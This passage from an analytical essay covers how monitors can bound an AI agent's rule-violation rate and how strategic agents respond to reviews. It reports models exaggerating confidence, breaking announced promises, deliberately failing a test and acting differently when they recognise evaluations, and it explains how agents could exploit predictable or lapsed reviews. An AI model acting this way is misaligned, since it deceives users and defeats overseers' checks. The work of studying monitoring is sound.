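If reviewers find real violations in a share *g* of reviewed tasks, the chance that they find none in *n* reviews is (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *g* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean reviews the 95% upper bound on *g* is about 3/*n*. If reviewers catch 80% of violations, the bound on the violation rate is 3/(0.8*n*). Reaching 1.25%, the threshold for unreviewed use in the earlier example, takes 300 clean reviews. Reaching the stricter threshold of 0.125%, for violations that do ten times the harm, would take 3,000.

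The monitor should recheck any flag before restarting the count, because even a system that never broke a rule would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 reviews without a false alarm.

The 95% confidence attached to the bound of 3/*n* means that if the rate were any higher, such a clean stretch would happen at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*. Reaching the same bound with 99% confidence takes about 50% more clean reviews. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that handles 4,602 test cases without failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The paper adds that this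 holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the test cases match real use.

In the two-type example, by contrast, 12 clean reviews were enough to end scrutiny, even after a flag. Part of the gap comes from the lower standard of proof, since those reviews only had to bring the average estimate below the threshold. But a monitor who started out thinking every rate equally likely would still need about 100 clean reviews to meet that standard.

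The rest of the gap comes from the prior, the monitor's beliefs before any reviews. The two-type monitor assumed that an agent violates its rules on either 0.5% or 30% of tasks. An agent with the 30% rate would have only a 3.5% chance of 12 clean reviews, so 12 were enough to make that rate unlikely. An agent with a 5% rate would have a 58% chance of 12 clean reviews, but the monitor had already ruled out such agents.

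### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method used by safety engineers, the assessor applies Bayes' rule with whichever of those priors gives the least favourable conclusion.

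For a clean stretch, Zhao and colleagues found what this worst case looks like. Let *θ* be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and suppose the aim is to show that the rate is at most a less demanding figure *b*. The worst prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *b*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* clean reviews, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *b* is then at least:

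*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Suppose the coding agent's monitor wants 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1.25%, and has some prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.125%. With 80% of violations caught, *b* is 1% and *ε* is 0.1%.

| Prior confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.125% | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|
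| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| 3/*n* bound, with no prior | about 300 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for autonomous vehicles. Under the 3/*n* method, the vehicles must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million. That prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the driving record, such as checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. Such evidence may be harder to find for a coding agent.

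The method also cannot support a failure rate lower than *ε*, however long the clean stretch. Bishop and colleagues describe engineers who are 99% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 and so think it safe to assume 1 in 1,000. If the engineers know nothing more, the remaining 1% could belong to a system that always fails, which would make the average failure rate about 1%. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until the system has also worked for a long time without failure.

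A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. For a bound of about 4 deaths per billion miles and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies, but Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles if one person does.

The amount of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred but had prior beliefs only about the total failure rate, worst-case confidence falls to zero after one failure, and no period without failures can restore it. This happens because those prior beliefs allow for the possibility that a good system almost never fails in that way,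 and the worst-case calculation has to include that possibility. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, a finite period without failures is enough to restore confidence. An assessor whose records do not distinguish the two kinds can also recover confidence, but Salako and Muhammad warn that this confidence may be dangerously optimistic. Records of an AI system's violations should therefore include what each violation was.

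A monitor can start using a system before collecting thousands of clean reviews. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft. Test flights cannot show that the type will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they may justify six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without failure, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. This works because people notice when an aircraft fails. They may not notice when the coding agent deletes a test, so six months of unreviewed work would add little to its record.

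### Records earned on easy tasks

A clean record also depends on what the system had to do. Suppose agent A does mostly easy tasks, while half of agent B's tasks are hard.

| | Violation rate on easy tasks | Violation rate on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 0.98% |
| Agent B | 0.4% | 8% | 50% | 4.2% |

Agent B is better at both kinds of task, but its overall violation rate is four times as high. A monitor that looked only at the last column would let A work unreviewed and keep B under review. If the monitor then gave A only hard tasks, it would lose an average of 5 per task under the earlier payoffs. To compare the agents fairly, the monitor should apply each agent's rates to the same mix of work. On an even mix, A's violation rate would be 5.25% and B's would be 4.2%.

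An agent that can choose its own tasks could build such a record on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues raise this concern about simple reputation scores, and they propose replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials from other parties, each for a particular kind of work, such as translating legal documents. A monitor could similarly keep separate figures for each kind of task, but each figure would then rest on fewer reviews, and the 3/*n* bound would apply to each one separately.

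The monitor can create misleading records by how it assigns work. Suppose it caps the size of distrusted agents' transactions, as in the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues. If larger transactions are also harder, the distrusted agents will earn clean records on easy work while the trusted ones collect violations on hard work.

Tomašev and colleagues also classify tasks by how easily someone can verify the result. Reviewers can check a mathematical proof or a piece of code more reliably than open-ended research. If they catch only 20% of violations in research tasks, they need 1,200 clean reviews, instead of 300, to conclude that the violation rate is below 1.25%.

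Some of a record can carry over to new work, but often less than one might expect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has driven safely through a winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

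Zhao and colleagues give a similar example with two cities. A vehicle has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers there. To support the same claim in the second city, the vehicle needs another 19 million miles there if the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the first city weaken the case for the second, because they also make it more likely that the first city is unusually safe and the second is not.

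Both examples assume that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old. A monitor who moves an agent from easy tasks to hard ones usually believes they are probably worse. In the two-city model, if an assessor has 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is safe in the first city, but no more than 10% confidence that the second city is as safe, the first city's record cannot support any claim about the second. The coding agent's monitor would have to start again by reviewing the agent's work on hard tasks.

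## Systems that behave well because they are watched

The calculations so far have assumed that the violation rate depends only on the system and its tasks. With a strategic system, the violation rate and the monitor's best review rate depend on each other, so the monitor has to work out both together.

### The inspection game

Suppose the coding agent gains 1 from an uncaught violation, loses 4 from a caught one, and gets 0 from complying. These values could represent anything that shapes the agent's conduct, such as a training score or continued use, and need not be in the same unit as the monitor's. A reviewer still catches 80% of violations, so violating on a reviewed task is worth −3 to the agent on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4). False alarms are rare enough to ignore here.

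| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Monitor 5, agent 0 | Monitor −95, agent 1 |
| Review | Monitor 4, agent 0 | Monitor −16, agent −3 |

If the monitor never reviewed, the agent would always violate, and the monitor would do better to review. If the monitor always reviewed, the agent would always comply, and the reviews would be wasted. In the only equilibrium, neither side can predict what the other will do on a given task. The agent violates on 1.25% of tasks, the rate at which the monitor does equally well whether or not it reviews. The monitor reviews 25% of tasks, so a violation is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 to the agent, the same as complying.

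In general, the violation rate is *c*/(*dh*), the lower threshold from the first example. If the agent gains *G* from an uncaught violation and loses *L* from a caught one, the review rate is *G*/(*d*(*G* + *L*)). Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs and on how well reviews work.

| Change to the example | Violation rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 25% |
| A caught violation costs the agent 9 instead of 4 | 1.25% | 12.5% |
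| An uncaught violation gains the agent 2 instead of 1 | 1.25% | 42% |
| A review costs the monitor 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.63% | 25% |
| An uncaught violation costs the monitor 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.13% | 25% |
| Reviews catch 95% of violations instead of 80% | 1.05% | 21% |

The harsher penalty in the second row doesn't reduce violations, because the monitor responds to it by reviewing less. If the monitor kept reviewing a quarter of the work, the agent would always comply. The monitor would then cut back on reviews until violations were worthwhile again. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent commits about 125 violations under either penalty. With the milder penalty, reviewers catch 25 of them and miss 100. With the harsher one, they catch about 12 and miss about 113. The monitor's savings on reviews exactly offset its losses from the extra missed violations, so it earns 3.75 per task in both cases.

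This result depends on the monitor being free to adjust how many tasks it reviews. If a fixed budget limits it to reviewing 10% of tasks, a harsher penalty can eliminate violations. Under that limit, an agent facing a penalty of 4 will violate every time, while one facing a penalty above 11.5 will always comply.

A monitor can also gain by committing to review a random 26% of tasks whatever happens. If the agent knows about this commitment, it complies, and the monitor's payoff rises from 3.75 to 4.74 per task. The commitment is hard to keep because each review then lowers the monitor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. A program that selects tasks at random, and that nobody on the team can easily switch off, would help.

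If all systems in this game have the same payoffs, past violations don't help predict future ones. An agent with ten flags and an agent with none each have a 1.25% chance of committing a violation on the next task, since the flags only show which violations the monitor happened to review. Replacing the flagged agent would achieve nothing, and flags would matter only if the monitor attached consequences to them, such as a strike limit.

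### Strategic agents among compliant ones

Suppose instead that some agents are compliant, meaning they never violate the rules whatever the consequences, and the rest are strategic. Let *λ* be the probability the monitor assigns to this agent being compliant. On a single task, the monitor is still indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing only when the overall probability of a violation is 1.25%, so a strategic agent violates with probability 1.25%/(1 − *λ*). That is 2.5% when *λ* is 50% and 12.5% when *λ* is 90%.

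The compliant agents therefore let the strategic ones break the rules more often. Adding more compliant agents leaves the overall violation rate at 1.25% until they make up 98.75% of all agents. Beyond that point, the monitor has no reason to review anyone, and the few strategic agents violate every time.

Over many tasks, a strategic agent also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, showed how this changes behavior in the case of firms that fight off competitors. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent with 100 tasks. Suppose nobody can review the work, but every violation comes to light after the task, perhaps because users report faulty code. The monitor can only use the agent or exclude it, and should exclude it when the probability of a violation is above 5%, as in the first example. A strategic agent gains 1 from each task it receives and 1 more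 if it commits a violation.

A monitor that knows the agent is strategic should never use it. The agent would violate on task 100, the last task, because it has no future to protect, so the monitor would exclude it. Nothing the agent does on task 99 can change that, so it would violate on task 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier task. Kreps and Wilson started from a game of this kind, the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. They pointed out that economists often talked informally about players building a reputation early on, but that this did not happen in some formal models with a fixed end.

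A chance that the agent is compliant by disposition changes the result. Working back from the end again:

- **Task 100.** A strategic agent violates. The monitor uses the agent only if *λ* is at least 95%.
- **Task 99, with *λ* at 92%.** If strategic agents always complied here, compliance would leave *λ* at 92%, the monitor would exclude the agent from task 100, and complying would have gained the agent nothing. If they always violated, compliance would prove that an agent was of the compliant type, so a strategic agent would do better to comply and violate on task 100. In equilibrium it therefore complies some of the time, just often enough that compliance raises *λ* to 95%. The overall chance of compliance is 92/95, or 96.8%, so the monitor is willing to use the agent. This works for any *λ* down to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.
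- **Earlier tasks.** Each additional task multiplies the required *λ* by another 0.95.

| Tasks left, including this one | Lowest *λ* at which the monitor uses the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If the monitor starts with *λ* at 50%, a strategic agent complies on each of the first 86 tasks, because a violation would gain it 1 but lose it all its future work. The chance of a violation is 2.6% on task 87 and 5% on each task from 88 onwards. At 5%, the monitor is indifferent between using the agent and dropping it. It keeps the agent with probability one half each time, and never has reason to take back an agent it has dropped. A strategic agent still working on task 100 is certain to commit a violation.

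Each time the agent complies on an early task, it gives up a gain of 1, so compliance is a loss when each task is considered separately. The same is true of the price cuts that Milgrom and Roberts studied. The number of tasks also matters. With only ten, the monitor would need *λ* to be at least 60% and would refuse the same agent at 50%. An agent that knows its monitor plans to replace it next week has less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects a year of work.

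The example also assumes that every violation is detected. If a monitor reviewed a quarter of tasks and caught 80% of the violations in them, only one violation in five would be detected and put the agent's future work at risk. The agent would then comply only while its future work was worth more than 5 to it, instead of more than 1, so it would stop imitating the compliant type earlier.

### Clean reviews without information

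The monitor in the 100-task example started with a 50% belief that the agent was compliant by disposition, and after 86 clean tasks, that belief should still be 50%. Both types comply on all of those tasks, so each task has a likelihood ratio of 1. The monitor was right to expect compliance on the next task, but the clean tasks provide no evidence about what the agent will do once its reputation has no value.

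The same problem arises on any single task if the agent knows when someone will review it. Suppose Monday's flag came from a surprise check, but the agent can predict every later review. In the two-type example, 12 clean reviews after a flag lowered the probability that the agent was unreliable from 36% to about 2%. If unreliable agents comply whenever they expect a review, the probability stays at 36% after 12 clean reviews or 1,200. The chance of a violation on unreviewed work also stays at 11%. The monitor can keep using the agent with full review, but the clean reviews don't justify reviewing less.

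Reviews provide a little evidence about an agent that sometimes fails to notice them. Suppose an unreliable agent recognises nine reviews in ten and violates on 30% of the tasks it believes are unreviewed, so that it violates on 3% of reviewed tasks. With the earlier error rates, a clean review has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 instead of 0.76, and the monitor needs about 160 clean reviews to shift the odds as far as 12 did before. If the monitor doesn't realise that the agent can recognise reviews, it will stop after 12.

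The bound of 3/*n* from the previous section has the same weakness. Three hundred clean reviews can support the claim that the violation rate is below 1.25%, but only on tasks that the agent believes someone will review. To estimate the rate on other tasks, the monitor has to review tasks that the agent cannot distinguish from unreviewed ones, for example by choosing them at random after the agent has finished. How well AI systems can recognise tests and reviews is an empirical question.

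A confirmed violation is informative even where clean reviews are not. If compliant agents never violate the rules, it proves that the agent is strategic, but the monitor need not exclude the agent for that reason. In the inspection game, the monitor knows from the start that the agent is strategic and still earns 3.75 per task by reviewing a quarter of the work. In the 100-task example, the monitor excluded an exposed agent only because it could not review the agent's work.

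### Reputation on both sides

A strategic agent has to estimate how likely the monitor is to review its work, and it can use the monitor's past conduct as evidence. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Lukyanov (2025) models the reputations of both sides together. In each period, a sender (here, the AI system) tells the truth or deceives, and a receiver (the monitor) trusts or checks. Both can see whether a check took place, but the receiver must check to find out whether the sender told the truth.

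Each side may be of a committed type. An honest sender always tells the truth, and a vigilant receiver always checks. The receiver's belief that the sender is honest is *λ*, and the sender's belief that the receiver is vigilant is *µ* (mu). If a strategic sender deceives with probability *σ* (sigma), then after a check that finds the truth, *λ* becomes:

*λ*/(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *σ*))

This is Bayes' rule, where (1 − *σ*) is the chance that a strategic sender would have told the truth. A truthful check improves the sender's reputation only to the extent that a strategic sender might have failed it. Starting from 50%, one truthful check raises *λ* to 59% if *σ* is 30%, to 50.6% if *σ* is 2.5%, and not at all if *σ* is zero, which is the imitation described above.

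If a check finds a deception, *λ* falls to zero and stays there, because the honest type never deceives and the checks are never wrong. Even when Lukyanov allows for noisy checks, a bad result ends the relationship only if the sender really deceived.

When the receiver trusts, *λ* does not change, since nobody learns what the sender did. This excludes the kind of evidence used in the 100-task example, where users reported faulty code. *µ* falls to zero as soon as the receiver skips a check, because a vigilant receiver would never skip one. If the committed type checked only a quarter of the time, a skipped check would be weak evidence and *µ* would decline gradually. That version would fit most monitors better, since few review everything.

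Lukyanov finds that the sender deceives only while *µ* is low, and that the receiver checks less as *λ* rises, because checks find fewer deceptions when the sender is more likely to be honest. The proof assumes that strategies depend only on the two current beliefs, and that a better reputation for honesty makes the future more valuable to both sides. The model predicts that inspections become less frequent as a good record grows, and that relationships tend to end in clusters after a burst of checks. Lukyanov suggests testing these predictions on tax audits, insurance claims and online platforms, but the paper contains no data.

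A more patient sender also needs fewer checks to deter it. In a simplified version, the sender must expect a check with probability (1 − *δ*)/*δ*, where *δ* (delta) is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. That probability is 25% when *δ* is 0.8, 11% when it is 0.9 and about 1% when it is 0.99. The formula assumes that a sender who survives a check gains the full benefit of deception in every later period, which is the most it could gain. A sender with less to lose would need more checks.

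Lukyanov argues that a temporary punishment can deter deception as well as ending the relationship does. The sender is checked constantly for a fixed number of periods, gains nothing from deception during that time, and is then trusted again. Of the paper's claims, this one would matter most to a monitor deciding what to do after a flag.

This equivalence warrants caution for two reasons. First, the proof compares probation with a form of termination that leaves the sender as well off as if it had gone unchecked, while the model's basic payoff equation gives the sender nothing after termination. If termination is worth nothing, a probation that ends in renewed trust is always somewhat milder, though a long one can come close. At a *δ* of 0.9, 20 periods of probation remove 88% of the value of the relationship that follows. Second, the model restores *λ* after probation to its level before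 the deception, although the receiver now knows that the sender is strategic. The equivalence therefore requires the receiver to ignore this knowledge, or at least to act as if it did.

A 2026 rewrite, *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, drops the claim. In this version, any finding ends the relationship, and the firm under inspection is unsure of the inspector's capacity. A constrained inspector rarely manages to audit, while a functioning one can audit more often by making an effort. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained. Lukyanov works through a two-period example in which the firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, as in the inspection game above. Audits detect 98% of violations, the inspector has a 72% chance of being constrained, and the firm has a 5% chance of being committed to compliance.

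| | Chance of an audit | Chance of a violation | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 20% | 46% | 37% |
| Second period, after a clean audit | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Second period, after no audit | 13% | 95% | 83% |

After a period without an audit, a functioning inspector makes its greatest effort, but the firm violates anyway because it considers a functioning inspector too unlikely. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap and proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run without audits always leads to it. The proof doesn't show that this happens quickly. In one set of examples, the number of missed audits that guarantees the trap ranges from 61 for an impatient firm to 9,892 for a very patient one, although the trap could begin much sooner.

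For the coding agent's monitor, this would mean that a month without reviews could raise the violation rate even if the reviewers were just busy and meant to catch up. It would also make a long flag-free history harder to interpret. Lukyanov shows that among strategic firms whose relationships survive, those with constrained inspectors become more common because they are less likely to be caught. Firms committed to compliance also survive, so an observer can't tell from survival alone whether a firm is committed to compliance or badly inspected.

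The rewrite also changes the formula for a clean review, which now raises *λ* to *λ*/(1 − *d*(1 − *λ*)*σ*), where *d* is the share of violations that a review catches. Suppose the coding agent, if strategic, treats each task as the last and so violates with the probability of 1.25%/(1 − *λ*) found earlier. Each clean review then multiplies *λ* by about 1.01, and 68 of them raise *λ* from 50% to the 98.75% at which the monitor stops reviewing. Until then, the chance of a violation on the next task stays at 1.25%. The monitor grows more confident that the agent is compliant but has no more reason to trust it with the next task, because a strategic agent uses its better reputation to violate more often.

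### Developers and users

The systems' developers also respond to monitoring. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a population of developers who build safe or unsafe AI and a population of users who decide whether to adopt it and how often to check it. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring. In the model, developers and users copy successful strategies rather than calculate an equilibrium.

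The model has three stable long-run outcomes:

- Developers build unsafe systems and users don't adopt them. This is stable if unsafe systems do users more harm than good.
- Developers build unsafe systems and users adopt them anyway. This requires that unsafe systems still benefit users on balance, and that the penalty for building them is smaller than the extra cost of safety.
- Developers build safe systems and users adopt them. This requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety.

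When unsafe systems are harmful and the penalty is large enough, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches.

Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations with a penalty of only a fifth of the extra cost of safety. When checking was cheap, developers still came to build safe systems, because users who checked would abandon unsafe ones. At a moderate checking cost, both groups' behavior cycled. Users stopped checking once developers were behaving well, developers then switched to unsafe systems, and users started checking again. When checking was expensive, users stopped doing it, developers built unsafe systems, and adoption collapsed. When the simulated users and developers learned by trial and error, safe development survived at higher checking costs, but it still collapsed once checking became expensive enough.

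A larger penalty makes developers behave more safely in this model, whereas in the inspection game it only reduces the number of reviews. This is because Bashir and colleagues apply the penalty to any developer whose unsafe system a user adopts, even if the user never checks it, so users cannot weaken the penalty's effect by checking less. A monitor can weaken it by reviewing less if its own reviews are the only way to catch a violation.

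## Whether AI systems respond to monitoring and to their reputation

The reputation models assume that an agent knows others will use its record, wants to be used again, and adjusts its conduct accordingly. An eBay seller usually fits this description without anyone arranging it, but the coding agent may not. It starts Tuesday's task with the same weights it had on Monday, plus whatever instructions and files someone gives it. If those don't include Monday's flag, the agent cannot know about the flag or be deterred by it.

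It is harder to establish whether the agent would care if it did know, because behaviour that looks like self-protection can have another cause, as with DeepSeek R1's deliberate failures on the arithmetic test. Recent experiments avoid this problem by giving a model a reputation and a reason to value it, then comparing its behaviour with the theory's predictions.

### Exaggerated confidence

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that knows its chance of success on each task and reports it to a user as high or low. The user then delegates the task to the agent or does it herself.

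In their experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Compared with doing the task herself, she therefore gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 60%.

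The agent earns the fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability. 80% of tasks are easy for a high-ability agent, and 20% are easy for a low-ability one. The user is unsure of the agent's honesty and ability, and she sees how it performs only when she delegates.

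A single event can raise her opinion of one quality and lower her opinion of the other. Suppose she starts at 50% on both, and strategic agents report high confidence on every task. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the user sees | Chance that the agent is honest | Chance that it has high ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| High confidence, then success | 46% | 75% |
| High confidence, then failure | 13% | 36% |
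| Low confidence, so she does the task herself | 100% | 20% |

A success slightly lowers the observer's belief that the agent is honest, because strategic agents report high confidence more often than honest ones do. A report of low confidence proves that the agent is honest, since no strategic agent would make one here, but it also suggests that the agent finds most tasks hard.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent could then report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. It would therefore exaggerate, and her belief would be wrong. Truthful reporting is possible in equilibrium only where the reports don't affect what the agent earns.

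In the final round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports high confidence whenever that might earn the fee. Let *h* be the user's belief that the agent is honest, and *q* the average chance that a task is easy for it, given her beliefs about its ability. The odds that a high report comes from an easy task, rather than from a strategic agent exaggerating about a hard one, are:

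*q*/((1 − *h*)(1 − *q*))

With the values above, she delegates only if these odds are at least 1.8. The less she believes in the agent's honesty, the more ability it needs:

| Belief that the agent is honest | Lowest belief in high ability at which she delegates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 0% |

Below these levels, she distrusts the agent and does the task herself whatever it reports. She also stops learning about its work. In the example that began at 50% on both qualities, one failure puts the agent below these levels.

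In the first round, a strategic agent weighs the current fee against the next one. If the user would still delegate after a failure, the agent always reports high confidence. If the user would stop delegating after a failure but not after a success, the agent exaggerates on every hard task only when the current round carries more than 46% of the weight in its total payoff. Below that, it exaggerates on some hard tasks, at a rate that depends on the user's beliefs. Making the agent even more patient does not lower this rate and only changes how the user responds in the second round.

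A strategic agent may also report low confidence on an easy task, but in equilibrium this happens only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so strategic agents have to outnumber them before a low report can look like a better sign of honesty than a high one.

### What the language model reported

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. The prompt explained the game, described the model as strategic and highly able, and included its true chance of success and the user's current beliefs. They tested 100 combinations of these beliefs and the weight on the current round, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

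The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its confidence on easy tasks, reporting high confidence on 98% of them. But it exaggerated less than the theory predicts. When the user was open to delegating and the current round had 65% of the weight, the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, but the model did so on 72%.

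The model's mistaken expectations explain much of the gap. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance of delegation at 68% on average. It also acted as if one failure could ruin its reputation when its reputation was secure. Its choices were consistent with these expectations. When its own payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

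In this experiment, reputation restrained the model somewhat more than it should have, but the result depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked only for a report, the model exaggerated more as the current round counted for more, but hardly responded to how honest the user thought it was. When they also asked it to predict the user's decision, the pattern reversed. Across five versions of the prompt, the rate of exaggeration ranged from 56% to 86%. A monitor therefore cannot assume that an agent will consider its reputation just because its instructions include that information.

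In another test, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chance of success.

| | Asked directly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The gap between its confidence on right and wrong answers also halved, from 28.5 to 13.9 percentage points, so its reports became less useful for deciding which answers to check. The researchers could not determine why accuracy fell.

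They then calculated that, at the 56% rate, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29% of this loss. The other 71% comes from missing information, since she still could not tell which high reports were true. If every agent were strategic, the trusting user would do better without any agent unless at least 64% of the agents had high ability.

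These results come only from one model's first-round reports. No user took part, so the researchers calculated how a perfectly Bayesian user would respond. They also assumed that strategic agents would always report high confidence in the second round. A smaller test suggests that low-ability agents exaggerate less than this, which would make the true loss smaller. Most importantly, the prompt gave the model its motive. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar motive, but the experiment did not test this. The 56% figure comes from a model playing an assigned role, and a coding agent at work might exaggerate more or less often.

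### Promises and trust scores

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied agents that could build a record over ten rounds. Groups of five played one of six economic games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. After seeing what everyone had done, each agent gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5. Its prompt in the next round included its own scores and comments about the others.

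The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in single-model and mixed groups, for about 126,000 agent-rounds in total. The table shows the share of announcements that agents in single-model groups of five broke in the first and last rounds of four games.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: splitting a bill rewards expensive orders | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
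| Public Goods: each gains by letting others contribute | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must give up a reward or all lose | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

None of the models lied at a consistent rate across games, so a monitor could not measure the rate in one game and apply it to another. Claude broke none of its 1,000 announcements in Weakest Link but 62% of its announcements in Volunteer's Dilemma. Where broken announcements were most common, the model's private plan had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

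Some of the declines in broken promises over ten rounds seem to be due to reputation, but an agent can also keep its word by announcing bad conduct in advance. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents ordered the expensive dish throughout, but after the first round they mostly stopped announcing that they would order the cheap one. In Public Goods, GPT agents learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute nothing, while Claude agents became more honest and also contributed more.

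Trust scores tracked how accurately agents announced their orders. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as their announcements became accurate, although everyone ordered the expensive dish in every round. Llama agents announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones, which left the whole group better off, but they gave one another an average trust score of 1.07. A monitor who used these scores to choose cooperative agents would have chosen badly.

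Low trust did not always lead an agent to protect itself. A Llama agent among four GPT agents gave them an average trust score below 2 but often followed their announcements. It earned 0.82 per round to their 2.37, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

The design is a weak test of deterrence. Agents saw the trust scores they gave but not the ones they received, and nobody could exclude an agent with a low score. The prompt also told every agent to maximise its own payoff. Shi and colleagues note that the improvements could come from simple habits triggered by the prompt instead of strategic learning.

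### Recognising a test

An agent can respond to monitoring, by behaving better when something suggests that people are watching, without caring about its reputation. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a related study with OpenAI. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) cites the study for the concern that tests of scheming may mislead because a model can behave differently depending on the situation it believes it is in.

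Developers were soon reporting the problem in their *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's view that suspicion of a test would rarely lead the model to refuse a real request. If so, refusals of that kind during testing are weak evidence of how the model would handle the same request in real use. For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explains that the model had often said it was in a test, so its behaviour might not match what it would do in a real case.

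Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they suspected a test, and treats this rate as a lower bound on how often they did suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could rank a test prompt above an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but they may not act on it.

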